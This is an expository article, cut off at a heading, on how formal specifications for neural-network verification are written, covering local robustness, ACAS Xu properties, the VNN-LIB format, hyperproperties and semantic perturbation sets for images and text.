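# Verifiable specifications for AI behaviours that cannot be described as a region of input space

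## What does a verifier need from a specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what it should. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Such a proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of the behaviour the system must show. Turing could use the existing mathematical definition of the factorial as his specification.

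Neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, come with no such definition. Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for them because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for these jobs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably have no use for the network. Researchers therefore pick properties that a good network ought to have and that somebody can write down. The most studied is local robustness, which requires a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) to keep its answer when the input changes slightly.

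People want other things from today's AI systems, such as a chatbot that refuses to help with a serious crime, is honest about what it is, and leaves the user's money alone until the user agrees. Whether such demands can be stated precisely enough for a proof depends on what a proof requires.

### The verification problem

Take a network N that turns one list of numbers into another. A specification for N usually pairs an *input set*, all the inputs for which it demands something, with an *output condition*, which must hold of the output for every input in that set. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write Φ for the test that picks out the input set and Ψ for the output condition. The verification problem is then whether the following is true:

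for every input x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(N(x)) holds.

A *verifier* is a program that looks for either a proof that the specification holds or a *counterexample*, which is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ. Albarghouthi gives a toy case in which the network returns its input unchanged. The inputs are all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the specification requires the output to be at least 1. The specification doesn't hold, because 0.99 is a counterexample. A tester who tried only 1, 1.03 and 1.1 would have seen all three pass.

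Testing checks inputs one at a time, so it cannot cover an infinite set of inputs. A verifier can, because it reasons about the whole set at once. Suppose a network computes max(0, 2x + 1), where x can be any number from 0 to 1. Then 2x + 1 is always between 1 and 3, and so is the output, since taking the maximum with 0 leaves a positive number unchanged. This proves that the output never exceeds 3 for any x in the range. Some verifiers work in much this way, computing ranges layer by layer through the network. Others translate the network and the specification into one large logical formula and use a solver to check it.

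A verifier that tracks only the range of each node can produce bounds too loose to prove a true property. For example, a network might copy an input x, which lies between 0 and 1, into two nodes and subtract one from the other. The output is always 0, but the verifier subtracts "0 to 1" from "0 to 1" and gets "−1 to 1", so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. Such a verifier is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is not *complete*, because a complete verifier, given enough time, correctly answers every question of the kind it handles.

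Completeness is possible in principle for a large class of networks. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any specification made of linear inequalities and the usual logical connectives if the network uses only linear steps and the function max(0, x), known as ReLU. In practice, verifiers run out of time. Albarghouthi points out that solving the resulting formulas is an NP-complete problem, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Many leading tools compromise by using branch and bound, which Ren and colleagues describe. These tools run a fast, loose method first, and where it fails, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again on each.

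A verifier gives a logic solver a formula that describes a counterexample to the property. The solver answers SAT if the formula has a solution and UNSAT if it has none, so SAT means the property is false and UNSAT means it is proved. In the toy case, the formula would describe an x within 0.1 of 1 whose output is below 1. Such an x exists, so the answer is SAT. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses this convention for every specification, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

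The competition's scoring shows how much weight the field puts on soundness. A correct verdict earns 10 points whether or not the property holds, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and run the network on it. Anyone can check a counterexample this way, but a claim of proof has no such quick check, so those who rely on it are trusting the tool. SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, samples points from the input set and can answer "unsat" when it finds no violation. Its own description labels that answer "high-confidence but unsound", which makes it a test result.

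### What people have specified so far

Most of the effort has gone into verifiers. Seshia, Desai and colleagues noted in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that little had been written about specifications, although interest in verifying networks was growing fast. In 2021, Albarghouthi called finding properties to verify one of the hardest and least discussed problems in verification. He agrees with colleagues who think specification is harder than verification, since "the hard part is asking the right questions".

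Seshia and colleagues classified the properties in use at the time both by meaning and by how much evidence it takes to catch a violation. For many properties, one bad *trace*, the record of a single run of a system, is enough. A *hyperproperty* concerns how several runs compare with one another. For example, showing that a higher income can hurt a loan applicant requires comparing the decisions for two applicants who differ only in income.

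| Kind of property | What it requires | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The whole machine behaves well: a moving car keeps its distance from obstacles | Usually one |
| Input-output relation | Inputs in one region lead to outputs in another | One |
| Local robustness | The answer stays the same near one given input | One |
| Global robustness | Any two close inputs get similar answers | Two |
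| Semantic invariance | Inputs that are equivalent for the task get the same answer | Two |
| Monotonicity | A larger input never gives a smaller output | Two |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway decisions | Two, or a whole population |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs come from the distribution that the network trained on | Many |
| Temporal | Events unfold over time as they should | Usually one |

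Their list also has room for properties of the training algorithm and for criteria that tell a tester when the tests have covered enough.

The first row matters most for what people now want from AI. Seshia and colleagues hold that when a network imitates human perception, its task is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to specify formally. The system around the network can still be specified. Nobody can define "obstacle" in pixels, but an engineer can define the distance between a car and the thing in front of it, and can require an automatic braking system to keep that distance above a minimum. This requirement applies to the car as a whole and does not specify what the network must do. When the group worked backwards from the car's specification to the network's inputs, they learned where to look for counterexamples but did not get a specification for the network.

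### From classifiers to language models and agents

Whereas a classifier takes in numbers and returns a class, a language model takes in text, which software first splits into *tokens*, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses to a given prompt. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, proves that these probabilities sum to one if generation is sure to end, which a length limit guarantees. It also shows that the probabilities of all complete responses with a given opening add up to the probability of that opening. For example, if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "cannot" a probability of 0.5 after it,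 the responses that begin "I cannot" have a total probability of 0.3.

This complicates both halves of a specification. The input side loses its familiar geometry, because sentences, unlike shades of grey, have no halfway points between them. Limiting the length of texts makes their number finite but still enormous: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of exactly twenty tokens. On the output side, it is no longer clear what counts as "the output". The last step in a language model, a function named softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every possible response has some chance of appearing. A flat demand that the model *never* produce a certain text is therefore trivially false. The specification has to either fix how the software picks tokens (for example, always the most likely one) or ask for a bound on a probability.

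An agent is a language model that acts over time using tools, for example to search the web, send messages, run programs or pay for things. Its trace is a long record of messages, tool calls and results, and what it sees next depends partly on what it just did. In Seshia and colleagues' scheme, a verifier receives three things: the system, the property and a model of the environment. An image classifier needs no separate environment model because the input set serves as one, but a shopping agent's environment includes every page that any shop might serve, even pages written to mislead the agent.

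Scale is a separate obstacle. The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The only sentence classifier had about 4,000, and its input was a list of 30 numbers. Large language models have billions of parameters. But a faster verifier would not help without a specification of what to prove.

### A three-part test

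A usable specification has to pass on three counts:

1. It has an input set that a machine can range over.
2. It has an output condition that a machine can evaluate.
3. Both match what people mean by the requirement.

To range over the set of harmful requests, a verifier has to draw conclusions about all of them together, including those that nobody has written yet. A program that labels one request at a time as harmful or harmless is useful for testing, but it is not enough for this. Evaluating a condition means returning a definite yes or no for any output, and always the same answer for the same output.

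The third requirement is that a specification capture what its author meant, which formal verification cannot show, as Amster (2026) points out in *claimcheck*. Even specifications for image classifiers fall short here. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that a specification should cover only the inputs that a network will receive in operation, and that in most cases those inputs have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. The written "constitutions" that some developers use to train their models, discussed in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), have the opposite problem. People can read and argue about them, but they have no formal semantics. Two principles may conflict, and there is no way to prove or disprove that a model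 complies with any one of them.

A specification can easily meet the first two requirements by sacrificing the third. For example, a machine can handle every part of the rule "whenever the prompt contains the word *bomb*, the response begins with *I cannot*". But the rule blocks a schoolchild's question about the Second World War, misses a request for bomb-making instructions that says "device" instead, and allows a response that begins with "I cannot" and then gives the instructions.

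Three requirements, all easy to say in plain English, run into different trouble.

The specification *a model refuses requests for help with serious harm* does not give a verifier a usable input set. Harmful requests can come in any language and phrasing, some spread over several innocent-looking messages, and no inequality or word list separates them from questions a nurse or novelist might ask. The output condition is nearly as hard to define, since a refusal can still reveal the dangerous information and a willing answer can be useless.

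*A chatbot says that it is an AI when sincerely asked.* The output condition seems manageable, because the expected answer is short and a checker could recognise most versions of it. Sincerity is harder to check. One user who types "are you a real person?" wants to know, while another has spent an hour writing a detective story with the chatbot and is speaking as the detective. Earlier messages often show whether the user is sincere, but two people could have word-for-word identical conversations in which only one of them means the question, and no set of texts can include one of those conversations and exclude the other.

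The specification "an agent makes no payment before the user confirms" can be checked on a finished trace with a few lines of code if the agent's software logs payments and confirmations as separate events. It also has a compact formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Proving that it holds on all possible traces is harder, because the proof must account for the environment. Whether the specification matches what people mean depends on how the log labels events. The log might record a confirmation when the user said "yes, that one looks nice" about a pair of shoes without agreeing to buy them, or when the user agreed to a price of 40 dollars that had become 400 by the time the agent paid.

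## What can constraints on numerical inputs and outputs express?

Verifiers work best with requirements much plainer than a refusal or a confirmed payment. The usual input set is a *box*, which gives each input number a lower and an upper limit:

a₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ b₁, a₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ b₂, and so on up to aₙ ≤ xₙ ≤ bₙ.

With two inputs, the box is a rectangle. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so the box has 3,072 pairs of limits. The output condition is usually a few linear inequalities, such as output 1 being below 1,500 or output 3 exceeding output 5.

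Local robustness fits this mould. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it for a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε as follows:

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a distance, which verifiers usually measure as the largest change to any single number. The inputs within ε of x then form a box running from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε in each coordinate. The output condition is also linear. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so with ten classes "the same answer" means nine inequalities, one for each rival class. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark in which every colour value of a photograph may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

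### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

The network assigns class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0, so y is 0.8 and the class is A. To check robustness, a verifier uses interval propagation, which carries the range of each quantity forward through the layers. For instance, 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest.

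| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| h₁ | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| y | 0.3 to 1.1 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

For ε = 0.1, the output stays above 0.3, which proves robustness, but for ε = 0.2 the range of y extends below zero and the result is inconclusive. The lower end of that range, −0.2, combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both.

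Splitting on the second ReLU shows that y is positive throughout the box, so the network is robust for ε = 0.2 as well. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative, h₂ is 0, so y equals h₁, which is at least 0.2. Otherwise, y equals (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, whose smallest value in the box is 0.4 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.2. The network is not robust for ε = 0.4, because the box then contains (0.4, 0.8), where h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.2 and y is −0.2.

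### Inputs with physical units

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the oldest benchmark in the field and still the best case for this kind of specification. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which turned sensor readings into advice, with 45 small networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Each returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

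*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced one of the first verifiers for such networks, defines ten properties. The third concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the other aircraft lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way
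- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other's at least 960.

For every input in this box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. An aviation engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can check whether those limits make sense. At these speeds, the two aircraft are less than a second apart. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks it applied to, in just under eight computing hours. The 2026 competition ran 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled every one.

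Even here, the specification could fail to capture what its writers wanted. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, so they planned to retrain the network. The researchers could consult that table for the intended answers, but nobody has such a table for refusals.

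### The language of the field

Verifiers need a common file format for such properties, and the competition has used one named VNN-LIB since its second edition. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, describe the principles behind its first version. A VNN-LIB file follows the convention of describing a counterexample, so for the small network above it asks for a point in the box where y is zero or less. For ε = 0.2, in the current version and without the line that gives the version number, it reads:

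```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The network itself sits in a separate file, in a format named ONNX.

Version 1.0 had only the assertions, which compared input and output numbers and could be joined by "and" and "or". That covers boxes, unions of boxes and the usual conditions on scores, at some length: Cordeiro and colleagues show a one-line robustness formula for a network with 792 inputs that fills a couple of thousand lines. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four more serious faults:

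1. It had no formal syntax. Teams wrote their own parsers, and their tools ended up accepting incompatible dialects.
2. It could describe only one network with one input array and one output array. Anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them first, and so verified a different file from the ones in use.
3. It had no numeric types. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which computers round, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. A proof for the exact network may fail for the rounded one.
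4. It had no formal semantics, meaning no definition of the mathematical problem that a file poses. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the right question.

Benchmark designers got around VNN-LIB's limits by moving part of the specification into the network. One team wanted to verify predictions for a power grid, whose physical constraints involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has neither, so the team added layers that compute how badly a prediction violates the constraints, and then capped that number.

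Alberti and colleagues automate this trick in CAISAR, a platform that lets users write properties in a richer language and compiles them for existing verifiers. They tried it on ACAS Xu, whose properties are in feet and radians but whose networks take rescaled numbers. The conversion normally happens outside the specification, where nobody verifies it. CAISAR turned it into extra network layers. This made verification harder. PyRAT, one of the leading verifiers, settled six of the ten properties in rescaled numbers but only two in physical units before time ran out. Another tool reported counterexamples to three properties that hold.

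VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, addresses all four faults. It has a formal grammar. A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can mark two of them as identical or as sharing a structure, so that a verifier can reuse its bounds. It can also constrain the values in a hidden layer. Every array has a numeric type, and an author who writes "real", as in the example above, explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues define the semantics mathematically and checked the whole standard in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the 2026 competition's main track came in a 2.0 version.

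The assertions have hardly changed. They are still *quantifier-free*, meaning they contain no "for every" or "there is". Each one takes numbers at fixed positions in an array, such as X[0], adds, subtracts or multiplies them, and compares the results. The only quantifier is outside the assertions, in the question of whether there is an input that makes them all true together. A requirement of the form "for every question there is an answer such that…" therefore cannot be expressed. A specification writer also cannot use a word unless its meaning is already defined by numbers at known positions. Access to hidden layers lets the writer limit the seventeenth number in a layer, but the writer still has to find out what that number stands for.

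### Comparing several runs

Within those limits, the format can also express hyperproperties, which compare several runs, by using several copies of the same network. For example, the 2026 benchmarks include monotonicity requirements for networks that estimate the size of a database query's result and networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to check such properties with a verifier that accepts only a box and a single output condition. Suppose a lender's network must give the same decision to applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute with, say, three possible values. One auxiliary network takes a single applicant and produces three versions, one for each value. Three copies of the lender's network each classify one version. A second auxiliary network compares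 the results and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when some class has the highest score, possibly tied, in all three. Together, these networks form one large network, whose input set is a box and whose output must be at least zero. Boetius and Leue prove that the large network meets this condition if and only if the lender's network has the fairness property.

Boetius and Leue build the auxiliary networks by hand to compute the required sets exactly, using identities such as max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b. The networks are not trained, unlike the specification networks that other researchers train to recognise a concept.

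These specifications are *global*, meaning that they cover every possible input, whereas local robustness covers only small regions around known examples. That makes them much harder to prove. *Reluplex* could check a global form of robustness only on small networks, because the check uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is not confined to a small input region. Boetius and Leue point to later successes by specialised tools but report no experiments of their own.

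Global properties are also easy to specify incorrectly. The obvious definition of global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to get the same class. Only a network that assigns every input the same class can satisfy this, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other. Boetius and Leue recognise this problem and propose weaker definitions, one of which only limits how much the scores may change between nearby inputs.

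Their definition of monotonicity has a similar flaw, at least as printed. It requires that an output not rise when a chosen input rises, but lets all the other inputs differ between the two runs. For example, suppose a risk score must not rise with income, and two applicants have equal incomes but different debts. The definition applies to the pair in both orders, so it forces their scores to be equal. Only a network that ignores everything except income could pass. Holding the other inputs fixed would correct the definition, but a verifier would have checked the faulty version without detecting the mistake.

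No repair to the formula will solve one problem with the fairness property. A lender can satisfy the property by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, but Boetius and Leue acknowledge that this is not enough for fairness in the real world. Other inputs, such as a postcode, may reveal much the same information.

### Distances between labels

Some requirements need curved functions. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, start from the observation that a self-driving car can afford to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. They give each pair of labels a distance d and limit the average distance between the true label i and the network's guesses:

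Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ t,

where P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j for input x. Suppose a picture of a truck gets 90% truck, 8% car and 2% frog, with car at distance 0.1 from truck and frog at distance 1. The average is then 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.028.

The probabilities come from the softmax function, which takes an exponential of every score yⱼ and divides by their sum. Multiplying through by that sum leaves an equivalent condition:

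Σⱼ exp(yⱼ) · (d(i, j) − t) ≤ 0.

Propagating bounds through the network gives a range for each score. Over that range, the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so the method lets each exponential take any value between the curve and the line. It treats the ReLUs in a similar way. The relaxed problem is convex, so standard algorithms can find its global maximum. If that maximum is below zero, the specification holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never produce the values that reach the maximum.

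Qin and colleagues took their distances from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and set t at 0.23 so that confusing two vehicles or two animals would count as a minor error. For changes of up to 6/255 per colour value, the share of test images with a proof came within 0.9 percentage points of the share for which a search found no counterexample. They also checked a condition containing squared terms, which says that a network simulating a pendulum with friction should never predict a rise in energy. For small changes to the pendulum's state, the method proved this for 70% of the test states, close to the 74% for which an exhaustive check on a fine grid confirmed it. Two pendulum networks had similar accuracy on test data, but for changes three times as large, one provably met the energy condition on 64% of test states and the other on 35%. Over 200 steps, the first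 network's pendulum came to rest, as a real one would, while the second's kept swinging.

In this family of specifications, the distance between labels comes closest to capturing meaning. It works because an image classifier has a short, fixed list of labels, and people can fill in a table of distances between them. There is no comparable table for inputs. Qin and colleagues found it hard to specify which inputs matter, a familiar difficulty, so they used small boxes around test images instead.

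### Why robustness dominates, and where boxes run out

Most published work also falls back on local robustness. Alberti and colleagues attribute this focus to the difficulty of defining correct answers for images and text. A robustness specification needs only an example, a label and a value of ε, so a thousand labelled photographs yield a thousand specifications. The meaning comes from the person who labelled the photograph, and the specification extends that label to inputs within ε of the photograph. Robustness does not even require the label to be right, since a classifier that labels everything a cat is perfectly robust. Where the 2026 benchmarks go beyond robustness, the inputs are mostly quantities that an engineer can name, such as the load on a power grid or the state of a drone.

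A request to a chatbot has no such coordinates. The model usually receives it as a series of token numbers, which are positions in a vocabulary list. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated, and a box that allows any number from 5,000 to 5,010 in each position contains mostly gibberish. For prompts of limited length, some formula for "harmful request" must exist, because the connective "or" lets an author list individual prompts, each as a box of zero width. But writing that formula would require someone to judge an astronomical number of prompts first. A shorter formula would require harmful prompts to be grouped together numerically, and they are not. "How do I poison a rat?" and "How do I poison a roommate?" differ by one word, while a Finnish translation of the second question may share no token with the original.

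A box around the pixel values of a screenshot of a harmful request does contain near-copies of the screenshot, so a verifier could in principle prove that the model's first word stays "Sorry" when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255. The proof would not cover the same text shifted ten pixels to the left, because the shift changes some pixels from black to white and puts the new image far outside the box. An ε large enough to include the shifted image would have to span the whole range from black to white, and that box would contain every possible image, including harmless requests. The one text benchmark in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, therefore draws its boxes around sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences.

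## How are changes that preserve meaning turned into input sets?

Shifting a screenshot ten pixels to the left takes it outside any useful box of pixel values, but the shift can be described by just two numbers, its horizontal and vertical distances. Many other changes that preserve a picture's meaning also need only a few numbers, such as an angle for a rotation, or brightness and contrast for a change of lighting. A specification can put a box around these numbers instead, with the pixels calculated from them. The resulting inputs form a *semantic perturbation set*, which contains everything that can be produced from one original by changes that people regard as preserving its meaning.

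### Changes with a formula

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write such a set for an image x as

{ g(x, ε₁, …, εₖ) : each εᵢ lies in its interval Iᵢ },

where g applies the change and the ε's say how much of it to apply. For brightness and contrast, g turns each pixel value p into

min(1, max(0, (1 + c) · p + b)),

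where c is the change in contrast, b is the change in brightness, and the outer limits keep the result between black (0) and white (1). With c = 0.1 and b = 0.05, a pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.6.

If u = (1 + c) · p + b, the formula equals max(0, u) − max(0, u − 1), which is a tiny ReLU network. Mohapatra and colleagues attach it to the front of the classifier. The image becomes a constant inside the enlarged network and the only inputs are b and c, so an ordinary verifier can work on a box of values for b and c.

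The obvious alternative is to work out how far each pixel can move and draw a box around the pixels. That box lets every pixel change independently, so it is full of speckled images that no change of lighting could produce. The difference is large. On one classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the pixel box gave proofs for hue shifts of 0.2 degrees around the colour wheel on average. The enlarged network, with its range split into parts, gave proofs up to 58 degrees, and a search found the first failures at 87. (For each image, the test asked only whether one randomly chosen wrong class could win.)

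Shifts by whole pixels are easier still, because there are finitely many and a program can try them all. Testing angles one by one leaves gaps, even with a grid of a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees.

Rotation is also hard to verify. Each pixel of the turned image is a weighted average of the old pixels that land near it, and the weights change erratically with the angle. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that when a common type of verifier, which uses straight-line bounds, certifies a set of images in one pass, it certifies every blend of them too. An upright "1" blended with a "1" on its side looks like a plus sign, so a single pass over all angles from 0 to 90 degrees would have to show that the network reads a plus sign as a 1. The verifier therefore has to cut the range into thin slices and prove each one. A naive version of this took around 40,000 slices. By sharing part of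 the calculation between slices, the group raised the average proved rotation for one network that reads handwritten digits from 0.6 to 46 degrees, with failures starting at 51. For a CIFAR-10 network, proofs stopped at about 11 degrees and failures started at 31, leaving the range in between unresolved.

Later work tightened the description of the rotated images. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) gives sound linear bounds for any sequence of such changes, such as a rotation followed by a scaling. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single straight line with several joined line segments, which follow the curve more closely.

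Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, went the other way and used a cruder, much faster verifier. It checks a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way on a handwritten digit in under a millisecond, where the system of Balunovic and colleagues takes 19 seconds. That is fast enough to run during training, which then penalises the network for the worst answer that the verifier cannot rule out on a small random slice of the range. Networks trained in this way were correct, with proof, on these shares of their test images:

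| Images | Rotation, either way | Correct on the original | Proved correct over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Larger photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 5° | 32.2% | 17.4% |

They also trained a network to steer a car from a camera picture. When the picture could be rotated by up to 2 degrees, the verifier could not rule out any steering angle in the full 180-degree range for a normally trained network. After training with the verifier, the range of possible angles averaged 5.4 degrees.

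*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis of combined rotation, shifting and scaling to popular classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Other methods handle large networks with *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the network's outputs. Yang and colleagues object that such methods have a small probability of declaring a region robust when it isn't. The guarantee also applies only to the voting version of the network, which may need 10,000 runs per image.

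Even a correct proof covers only the inputs its formula describes. Yang and colleagues rotate a stored picture and, by default, fill the empty corners with black. When a real car tilts, its camera captures more road and sky in those corners, so the proof covers images that are close to what the camera would record, but not the same.

### Sets that a generative model draws

Nobody has a formula for fog, or for how a face looks when the head turns. A *generative model* can stand in for one. It is a network g that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The specification for the network N under test becomes:

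for every z in Z, Ψ(N(g(z))) holds,

where Z is a line or a box of latent codes. As before, the verifier treats g and N as one long network.

Mirman and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used the straight line between two codes to define the input set. They asked whether a classifier for "is bald" keeps its answer while the generated head turns from one orientation to the other. The usual relaxations proved nothing meaningful about such lines, so they built a verifier that tracks the line through the layers more exactly. It can also bound the probability of each answer when codes are drawn at random from the line.

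*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses boxes and other balls as input sets. An encoder, a network that turns images into codes, gives the original image the code z₀. The set contains every code whose chosen coordinates stay within ε of those in z₀. The classifier and the generator share the encoder, so the verifier starts from the code and does not process pixels. The proof therefore takes little compute, but it covers only codes. A real photograph of the same person with the head turned may get a code outside the set, depending on the encoder, which the proof does not check.

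Sometimes people have examples of a change but don't know how to parametrise it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns the input set from data, such as photographs and corrupted copies, and evaluates the result using measurements averaged over a test set. Some real corruptions can lie outside the learned set even when the average is good.

A generator can also widen the scope of a specification. *Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (Fijalkow, 2019) replaces the usual finite list of test images with a generator, so that robustness has to hold over a very large and representative collection. *Generate and Verify* (2020) goes further by using a generator that takes a description of the scene as input. If the generator draws an object at a given position, that position is the correct output for a network that estimates positions. The specification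 can therefore require the output to be correct, whereas robustness only requires it not to change. The paper acknowledges that the generator brings an empirical component into the analysis.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the same idea to a controller that uses camera images to taxi an aircraft along a runway. Each image consists of 128 numbers, but two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centreline and its heading error. Replacing the camera with a generative model makes the controller a function of these two numbers, so existing tools can follow the aircraft's motion step by step.

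In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state that the safety guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generator models the camera faithfully. If the generator never draws glare on a wet runway, a proof does not cover that glare. The generator may also draw two centrelines for some codes, which can lead the verifier to report a counterexample that would never occur in a real flight.

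They also point to a subtler fault in earlier work. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a popular type of generator, vary their output using random noise, and a box of noise values doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. If a verifier proves a property for all noise between −1 and 1, an engineer still can't tell whether the proof covers dusk. Their replacement generator has a few inputs with physical meanings, such as lighting, each with its own interval. It reproduces unseen frames better than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

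Their verification procedure settled every case of an emergency-braking benchmark that uses a GAN, where the best earlier tool had left 38% undecided. On the colour version, with their own model in place of the camera, it settled over 80%. The settled regions include those where the procedure found a crash, so these figures measure how much the verifier can decide, not how safe the car is. The model learned from simulated camera images, so a claim about a real road also depends on the simulator being faithful.

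### Lists of substitute words

The simplest semantic perturbation set for text starts from a list of acceptable replacements for each word and contains every combination, including the original words. If "film" may become "movie" or "picture", and "good" may become "great" or "fine", then "the film was good" yields nine sentences. A twenty-word review with five options per word yields almost 10^14 versions.

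*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia and colleagues (2019) avoided running the network that many times. A language network represents each word by a vector, so the verifier can draw one box per word, around the vectors of all the options for that word, and pass these boxes through the network with interval propagation. The boxes also contain points that belong to no word, which can make a proof fail, but a proof that succeeds covers every listed sentence.

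Here the input set is exactly the set of sentences that its author wrote down, which is unusual, but the lists may be wrong. Replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, in which case the network should change its answer. Only some research groups check their lists for this. The lists also contain no new sentence structures, so "the film was good" never becomes "I enjoyed it".

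Deleting words from an input gives another kind of set. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues verified that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted. This property compares runs of the model, as the monotonicity requirements for database and engine networks do.

In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the deterministic proofs mostly concern networks with about 100,000 parameters, though a few cover transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) with around a million. Randomised smoothing over word changes reached models with about a billion parameters in 2023, but its guarantee is weaker because it is probabilistic and applies to a vote over thousands of altered sentences. Both groups of models classified text, and none of the specifications dealt with a written reply.

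### From a sentence to a rectangle

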